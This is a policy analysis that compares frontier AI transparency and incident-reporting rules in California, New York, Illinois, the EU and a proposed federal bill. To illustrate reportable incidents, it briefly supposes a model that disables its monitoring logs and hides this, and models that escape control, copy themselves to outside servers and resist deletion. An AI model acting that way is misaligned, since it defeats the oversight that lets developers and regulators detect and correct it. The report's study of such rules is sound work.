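# Aligning frontier AI transparency rules across US states, federal law and the European Union

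## The transparency laws and the ways to align them

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Companies must also follow the commitments they publish, but they don't need government approval before releasing a model. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union imposes comparable duties through its AI Act. Congress has debated a national law but has not passed one.

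The American laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and also exceed a revenue threshold. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Both sell their models across the United States and in Europe, so all of these rules apply to them at once. The state laws define catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

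### The three duties

Only large frontier developers have to write a frontier AI framework. This standing document explains how the developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which results it treats as too dangerous, what safeguards then apply, how it protects its model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and how it governs all this internally. A framework might, for example, commit a developer to test every new model on whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and to add filters that block such requests before releasing any model that scores above a set threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California law, lists ten topics that a framework must cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*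 repeat the list almost word for word.

The developer chooses the test and the threshold, but a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute in all three states. This gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The list of topics and the duty to publish a justification for any material change limit this vagueness somewhat.

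Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. For example, a developer might report that its new model produces text and images, that the terms of use forbid weapons work, and that an outside laboratory tested the model and found that it offered little help with cyberattacks. Developers already publish long documents known as system cards or model cards, and all three statutes allow them to include the required information there.

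Incident reports go to the government, and the state laws exempt them from public-records requests. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois or 15 days in California. For example, a model might switch off the logs engineers use to monitor it and conceal the fact during ordinary work, outside any test designed to provoke such behavior. This is a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

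Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clauses in all three statutes cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still provide the basic transparency report and the incident reports, but those clauses set no civil penalty for failing to do so.

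### The four regimes

In early December 2026, two of the four regimes bind developers: California's and the EU's.

| Regime | Adopted | Start date | Authority | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | No |
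| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for the other two state laws. It protects employees who report dangers, which the RAISE Act does not, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. New York's regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Even if the two laws match when they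 take effect, they could therefore diverge later without another vote in either legislature.

New York is already preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

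The Illinois statute postpones both the framework and the independent audits until 1 January 2028. Registration begins in 2027, and the text sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* mentions the audits alongside that date, so readers could miss the delay. The extra year for the framework probably matters little to a large developer that has had to publish one under SB 53 since January 2026. The delay matters more for the audits, because neither California nor New York requires them.

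The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers far more than frontier models. The relevant rules generally require providers of general-purpose AI models to produce technical documentation. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting among the obligations that California, New York and parts of the AI Act have in common.

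The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to a safety framework, a report on each model, and incident reports, which are similar to the three American duties. They send the full framework and model reports to the AI Office, while American developers must post theirs on a website. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind a company whether or not it signs, and one that doesn't must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

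### Five ways to align rules

The simplest way to align the laws is to copy the text, which is how the American laws came to resemble one another. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York then rewrote its own law to fit California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of both. Copying requires no one's permission, but it doesn't reduce the number of filings. A developer subject to three identical statutes must still report the same incident three times, and each state's officials and courts may interpret the same wording differently.

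Under deemed compliance, one government accepts compliance with another's standard as meeting its own, which removes the second filing, or at least the second standard. All three state laws let the state designate a federal incident-reporting standard and accept compliance with it, but this requires a federal standard to exist. Davis Polk noted in its account of the final RAISE Act that none did, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute since. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would accept European rules instead. A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would satisfy that bill's requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

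Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own rules but accepts the other's approvals, tests or filings as good enough, as when two countries honor each other's driver's licenses. Substituted compliance is the usual term when one regulator accepts a foreign regime in place of its own rule, whether or not the other regulator does the same. The three state laws have neither arrangement among themselves. Their deemed-compliance clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance, so filing a report in New York does not satisfy the duty to file in California, even if the two documents are identical.

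The remaining two methods involve preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum for frontier developers that replaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. The federal minimum wage works the same way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a floor in November 2026 for her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers. A floor requires someone to decide which rule is stricter, which is easy for two deadlines but much harder for two differently designed audits.

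Under ceiling preemption, federal law sets a rule that states may not add to, so it displaces stricter state rules as well as weaker ones. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have displaced for three years state laws aimed at the development of AI models, while leaving room for state laws on their use. States similarly preempt rules made by their own cities and counties. SB 53 overrides local ordinances adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

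The choice between a floor and a ceiling affects how much state law is displaced. The displacement itself can happen through express or conflict preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that identifies the state rules it displaces. In conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state rule without such a clause, because a company cannot obey both it and federal law or because the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a federal statute required developers to keep certain incident reports secret and a state required them to publish the same reports, the state rule would be set aside. Two different deadlines do not ordinarily make it impossible to obey both laws, because a developer that files within the shorter one has met both. Conflict preemption alone would therefore leave much of the present variation in place, unless a court found that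 the variation frustrated a federal purpose.

### Duplication or protection

All these methods remove differences between regimes, and some of those differences may be worth keeping. How much of the variation is costly duplication, and how much protects people?

The summaries of risk from internal use look like duplication. From January 2027 a large developer will owe them to agencies in three states, normally every three months, and the three statutes describe the document in nearly the same words. The third agency might notice something the other two missed, but that is a weak reason to require three filings. The Illinois audit, by contrast, lets an outsider with access to unredacted documents check whether a developer follows its framework, and a national rule that dropped the audit without a substitute would lose that check. The reporting deadlines are harder to judge. Officials who learn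 of an incident on the third day have twelve more days to respond than officials who learn on the fifteenth, and the developer could file everywhere on the third. But a report written in a hurry by engineers busy with other work may also be worse.

People in the debate sort these cases differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel held in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and argued for a single national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct clashes between state and federal law. Doug Fiefia,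 a Republican state representative from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected that a three-year bar on state action is too long in a field that changes this fast. Schruers's point about small businesses is stronger for AI rules in general than for these laws, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The legal texts are the starting point because they establish what a developer must do and where two duties overlap. They don't show what compliance costs or whether anyone in the receiving agency reads the reports. Cost estimates must be read with attention to who made them and what they cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that CCIA's figure for the savings from preemption rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.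 The figure also covers state AI laws as a whole, so even if every assumption held, it would not show the cost of a second incident report.

Developers' public positions are evidence of what they want, and sometimes of what they would concede, but their conduct is better evidence where it exists. A company that publishes a single framework for every jurisdiction is probably not much burdened by small differences in wording. One that withholds a model from a state, or moves work to escape a rule, has shown that the rule burdens it. There is little conduct to examine so far, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect.

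Older fields have a longer record of aligning rules. Regulators in finance, data protection and cybersecurity have all had to decide when to accept another authority's rules, and US states have been drafting uniform laws for more than a century. Their experience can show which arrangements last and what the parties had to agree on first. How much of it applies to frontier AI depends on whether the field has anything as settled as banking's capital ratios for regulators to agree on.

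## Thresholds, definitions and deadlines side by side

The three state laws share almost all of their definitions, while the European rules differ far more. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, uses the states' terms but changes several definitions, some by only a few words.

The California text compared here is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York replaced the whole RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California, so earlier law-firm notes often contain outdated numbers. The federal text is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. The EU reporting deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

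| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | More than 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning | Adds to the original training run | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Adds to the total; a company that modifies another's model takes on duties above one third of the original compute | Adds to the original training run |
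| Size test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | Over 36 months, with affiliates. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Risk covered | One incident contributing to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Same figures as SB 53; adds cyber weapons |
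| Reportable incident | Weight theft or loss of control causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Death; serious harm to health, property or environment; infrastructure disruption; rights violations; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | As SB 53, but weight theft and loss of control count without injury |
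| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
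| Independent audit | None | None | Annual from 2028 for large developers | No annual compliance audit; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Annual for large developers; continuing assessment for very large ones |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as RAISE Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

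In all four American texts, the 24-hour notice goes to an authority that can act on the danger, such as the police, which may not be the agency that receives ordinary reports.

### Which models and companies count

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that justify the systemic-risk label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. The American definition depends only on whether a general-purpose model exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities.

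Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^25 operations and sells it in the US and the EU. That is half the American threshold and five times the European one. The company has no duties for the model under the three state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. If the company later adds more than 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, the total passes 10^26 and the American duties apply too.

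California makes one partial exception for smaller models. SB 53's employee protections cover foundation models in general, so a safety engineer who reports a catastrophic danger from the 5×10^25 model is protected from retaliation, but only if the company also trains a model above 10^26.

The gap between the two thresholds could widen. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, raise the federal compute threshold but not lower it. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold in light of technical progress, so rulemaking could narrow the gap only if the Commission raised the EU threshold.

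It is not always clear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, training it further for a particular purpose, counts as a frontier developer. Suppose a start-up spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning an openly available model whose original training took 3×10^26. The finished model is over the American threshold, but the start-up is probably not a frontier developer in California or New York, where the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Its status is less clear in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, whose definitions omit those words.

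The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a numerical threshold for the same question. A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. To take on those duties, the start-up would have to use over 10^26 operations, a hundred times what it did use.

The size tests determine which developers have the heavier duties. For example, a company might have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over the past 36 months, earned $300 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion on AI development. All three states would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer because its revenue cannot have passed $500 million in any one year. It would have only the lighter duties, which don't include a framework, internal-use summaries or an audit.

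Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would be a large frontier developer because its revenue exceeds $50 million and its spending exceeds $1 billion. It would have to publish a framework and follow it, hire an auditor every year, send the government risk summaries every three months, file a statement of who owns it and pay a fee. In the EU, its size does not affect whether the systemic-risk duties apply, but it does affect the maximum fine. Even if the company earned all $300 million in one year, 3% of that would be $9 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

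Counting spending makes sense because a laboratory with a few billion dollars from investors can train a dangerous model before it has sold much. But the bill requires a company to meet both tests, so it would exempt some companies that the states cover. For example, an established firm with $2 billion in annual revenue might train one frontier model and spend $700 million on AI over three years. It would count as large in California, New York and Illinois, but not under the bill.

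The state laws base a company's status on the previous calendar year, so a developer can know its status each January. The bill would recalculate status on the first day of every month, but would give a newly large developer at least 90 days before the framework, audit and registration duties begin.

All four American texts count affiliates' money, to stop a rich parent from avoiding the rules by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the federal bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws also cover direct control. Read literally, the federal wording would leave out a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This is almost certainly a drafting error, since it would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates, but a developer's lawyers could try to exploit it.

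### Which harms and incidents count

The states and the FRONTIER Act use the same casualty and damage figures to define catastrophic risk, but they differ on what kind of help with weapons counts. State law covers "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal bill covers assistance "that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons. If a model taught a novice a routine laboratory step that no public source explains, that would not clearly be expert-level assistance, but it would fit the federal wording. All four texts exclude risks from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model.

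The EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty threshold. It covers harms that spread at scale from the most capable models, including harms to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The American definitions contain nothing like harmful manipulation. A chatbot that systematically pushed millions of users toward a false belief could be a systemic risk under the EU's rules, but it would not be a catastrophic risk under California's unless it also led to mass casualties or enormous damage in one of the listed ways.

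The most important difference among the American texts is in how they define a reportable incident. The state laws count theft of model weights or loss of control only if there is a death or an injury, while the US House of Representatives bill counts both without that condition.

SB 53 also has a broader version of the definition in its chapter on employees, where weight theft counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, even without an injury. This version helps determine which employees are protected, but it creates no duty to report to the state.

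The EU has a comparable split between the AI Act and the Code. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft of weights is not yet a serious incident under the Act if it has hurt nobody.

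### Weights stolen on a Monday at noon

At noon on Monday, an engineer at a large developer finds that an intruder has copied the weights of the company's newest model. The model exceeds every compute threshold, and the developer sells in all the relevant markets and has signed the Code. Whom must the developer notify?

| Regime | If nobody has suffered an injury | If the theft has already led to an injury |
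|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No incident report due | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days (the Tuesday two weeks after the next day's) |
| RAISE Act | No incident report due | DIGIT, by Thursday noon |
| SB 315 | No incident report due | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General, by Thursday noon |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, by Saturday | AI Office, by Saturday |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Under Secretary of Commerce, by Thursday noon | Under Secretary of Commerce, by Thursday noon |

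Theft of model weights is one of the most serious security failures an AI developer can have. The company must report it to the EU by Saturday, but doesn't have to report it to California if nobody has been injured. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January use California's definition, so they won't require a report either. This seems like a mistake in the state laws, because a warning is much less useful once someone has used the weights to hurt people.

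The states' 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents that put someone in imminent danger, and under the state definitions a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. Read literally, the state laws would not start the deadline even if the thief announced a plan to use the model in an attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline would start, and the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency by noon on Tuesday. Most companies would call the police anyway, but the state laws don't clearly require it.

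Other state provisions still apply to the theft. A large developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents, and failing to follow the framework is a violation whether or not the theft is reportable. If the company says on Wednesday that its weights are safe, that could also be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

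State incident reports can be short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York uses the same four items. Illinois requires the first three in the report itself and includes internal use in the form that the agency must create. The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern but lets the Under Secretary require more. All of these rules allow developers to amend their reports as they learn more.

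European reports take more work. The Commission published a template in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the template's fields match the information required under the Code. A signatory describes the chain of events, the harm, the evidence that its model was involved and how the signatory responded. It must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after the incident ends.

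The deadline for the first European report depends on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for a death is ten days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a deadline of fifteen days for serious harm to health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. These differences, including the longer deadline for a death than for a breach, probably reflect how quickly each kind of harm can spread and how long a developer needs to work out whether its model played a part.

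Developers may hesitate to report a serious incident if doing so looks like an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has said that it is not one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such assurance.

### Audits and penalties

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both provide for an annual outside audit, in nearly the same words. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier-model safety and may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The Illinois audit covers the developer's compliance with the whole section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, while the federal audit would cover only compliance with the framework.

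Unlike any state law, the bill would have a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. Risk mitigation would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The organization would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model.

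A developer could pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak framework, but that would not be enough to pass the federal assessment, at least if the assessor did the job properly. The federal assessor, however, would have to put a value on a model's benefits and on a small chance of disaster, and there is no agreed method for doing either.

The EU has no equivalent of Illinois's annual audit, which checks whether a company kept its promises. The Code instead calls for independent outside evaluators to test what models with systemic risk can do, except in some cases, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

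The maximum penalties are similar for a brief violation but can differ widely for one that continues. Suppose a large developer releases a model and publishes its transparency report 30 days late. In California, the maximum is $1 million if a court treats the delay as a single violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same two figures for Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would count each day separately, for a maximum of $30 million. In the EU, a developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover faces up to $300 million for breaching its duties under the AI Act. Courts and the Commission may impose far less than these maximums.

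The penalties also apply to different parties. In Illinois they cover large developers that fail to obtain the required audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would apply to every frontier developer, including the smaller ones that the states' main penalty clauses exclude. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

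Failing to register carries separate, much smaller penalties. New York can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates there without a current disclosure statement, compared with $10,000 per day under the bill.

### What one filing can cover

Most of these differences don't force a developer to do the same work twice. A single framework can cover the states' ten topics and the FRONTIER Act's nine, which include internal use under the decision whether to use a model at all. A single transparency report can satisfy every US regime if the developer publishes it no later than the model's release and puts the risk summaries in machine-readable form, as Illinois and the bill require. Under the Code, the developer must also give the AI Office a model report before placing the model on the EU market. That report is more detailed but would draw on much of the same evidence.

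When an event is reportable everywhere, meeting the shortest deadline also meets the others. A developer that notifies all its regulators within 72 hours satisfies both the 72-hour and 15-day rules, unless imminent danger requires notice within 24 hours or a disruption of critical infrastructure triggers the EU's two-day deadline. An annual audit with the Illinois scope would also cover everything in the federal audit. A developer can send its internal-use summaries every three months without arranging a schedule with any agency. If it prefers another reasonable schedule, it only has to notify the state in California, but New York, Illinois and the federal bill require the agency's agreement.

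Reporting everything everywhere, however, could leave a company with less confidentiality than staying silent. The states' public-records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents, but the states' definitions of that term exclude a theft that has hurt nobody, so the exemptions might not protect a report about one. Other exemptions may apply, such as those for trade secrets, but a company would want to confirm that before filing.

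Using one framework for every market has a similar drawback. If a large developer copies a European commitment, such as using outside evaluators before every release, into the framework it publishes under state law, California's Attorney General may be able to sue if the developer breaks it. Writing two separate documents avoids this, but the developer then has to keep them consistent.

Some duties need separate work whatever the company does:

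- The EU's assessment of manipulation, fundamental rights and other risks that the American definitions leave out.
- Follow-up reports to the AI Office after a serious incident.
- Registration with each authority, including a list of owners. New York's statement lasts two years unless something material changes, whereas the federal one would last one year.
- Assessment by a licensed verification organization, if the FRONTIER Act passes and the developer is very large.
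- Unredacted copies of published documents for the Under Secretary, where the states only require the developer to keep them for five years.

Direct conflicts, where obeying one rule means breaking another, are very hard to find. The closest case is a model that a developer deploys under national security secrecy obligations. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer delay the public report if it sent a copy to the Under Secretary. The state laws allow no such delay, but they permit redactions for national security, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The FRONTIER Act would also displace much of the state law on these subjects, so many of the remaining overlaps would not arise.

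### Words without a settled meaning

Officials and courts may interpret identical terms differently or give different terms the same meaning. The New York State Senate text requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A document that satisfies California might therefore fall short in New York. DIGIT could interpret New York's wording as requiring tests, numbers and named safeguards, or as adding nothing to California's standard. Since New York modeled its law on California's but changed this wording, a developer would be wise to assume that the difference matters.

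The reporting deadlines also depend on interpretation. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, while the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can begin once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose the theft has led to an injury, and the company's logs point strongly to both on Monday, but investigators confirm them only on Friday. New York's deadline could then expire on Thursday, while California's 15 days might not start until Friday. The two deadlines would be 16 days apart, instead of the 12 days if both periods had started at the same time.

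Developers must publish a new transparency report after a substantial modification. Under state law, a large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Under Secretary write the criteria. Developers update their models constantly, so this definition could affect the number of reports more than any other, but no one can estimate the effect until the criteria exist.

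None of the American texts defines "loss of control". It might mean a model that copies itself to an outside server and resists deletion, or an agent that ignores an instruction for two minutes before an engineer stops it. Under the state texts, the incident must involve death or injury, which excludes most borderline cases. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so a large developer could file reports every week under a broad reading and almost none under a narrow one.

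## How New York rewrote its law to match California's

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, defined reportable incidents far more broadly than California's law does. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul reached a deal with lawmakers that narrowed the definition. The act's successive texts show what New York gave up to match California's law and what it kept.

### From the June bill to the March amendment

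Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill they introduced in March required outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Amendments removed both provisions before the vote. Bores's office thought New York's general labor law already covered most of the employee protections.

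The bill reached Hochul only on 9 December, according to the legislative tracker Open States. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had seen her edits, reported that she proposed to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise.

The two sides settled on a chapter amendment. In New York, a governor who objects to parts of a bill can agree on changes with its sponsor and the legislature's leaders, then sign the bill as it stands. The legislature then passes the changes as a separate bill.

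Hochul therefore signed the June text unchanged on 19 December. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and announced the agreement to change it. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment repealed the entire article she had signed in December and replaced it with a new one.

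The December text was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law. Read literally, it banned the release of unreasonably dangerous frontier models for eight days, with fines of up to $30 million, until Hochul signed the amendment.

The two-step procedure has also led to errors in some descriptions of the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an annual audit and an employee-protection section among the provisions the March amendment removed. The text Hochul signed in December contained neither, so the amendment agreed with the governor cannot have removed them.

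### What moved to California's wording

The text on the left below is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which is both the June bill and the December law.

| Provision | June and December 2025 | March 2026 | Model for the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; also models distilled from one at a cost above $5 million | Over 10^26 operations at any cost; no mention of distillation | California |
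| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | California |
| Other frontier developers | No duties | Transparency and incident reports | California |
| Harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | California |
| Standing safety document | Safety and security protocol; state officials may read it with almost no redactions | Frontier AI framework; the developer keeps the unredacted copy | California |
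| Report on each model | None, but developers keep detailed test records | Transparency report | California |
| Risks from internal use | No separate filing | Regular summaries to the state | California |
| Release of dangerous models | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction | California |
| Reportable incidents | Include weight theft and failed safety controls, with evidence of increased risk | Weight theft only with death or injury | California |
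| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour emergency notice | New York; California for the emergency notice |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | California for the first violation |
| Registration and fees | None | Ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | New York |
| Regulator | Attorney General and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | New York |

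Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the revenue test as a narrowing of the law, which it is for some companies. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model above 10^26 operations would have faced every duty under the December text but now faces only the lighter ones.

But suppose an established company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model of the same size for $60 million. The December text would not have covered that model, because its compute cost was below $100 million. The March text covers it and gives the company the full set of duties. The California wording is better in this respect, because computing power tends to get cheaper and the old cost test would have exempted more models over time.

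Dropping distilled models from the definition is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. A large developer might spend $10 million distilling its newest model into a version that takes a tenth of the computing power, and release only the small one. The December law would have treated the small model as a frontier model. Under the March law, it probably falls outside the definition, even if it can help somebody build a weapon nearly as well as the large one can.

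The most important provision New York dropped was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The Attorney General could have sought a fine and asked a court to stop a release. Under the amended law, a large developer may release a model that its own tests show to be very dangerous, as long as it summarizes the results truthfully and follows its framework. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can choose whether to forbid such releases.

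Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified here. The December text did not say how much risk was unreasonable. Courts routinely apply reasonableness tests in negligence cases, but they can draw on centuries of precedent, and frontier AI has nothing comparable. A developer could not have known in advance whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of critical harm was too high.

The complaint about vagueness does not explain the other cuts. A $30 million maximum penalty is as specific as a $3 million one, and the clause on distilled models included a definition and a dollar figure. The law had also clearly required developers to let the Attorney General read their safety protocols on request and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Those changes make sense as a way to match California's law or to satisfy the companies.

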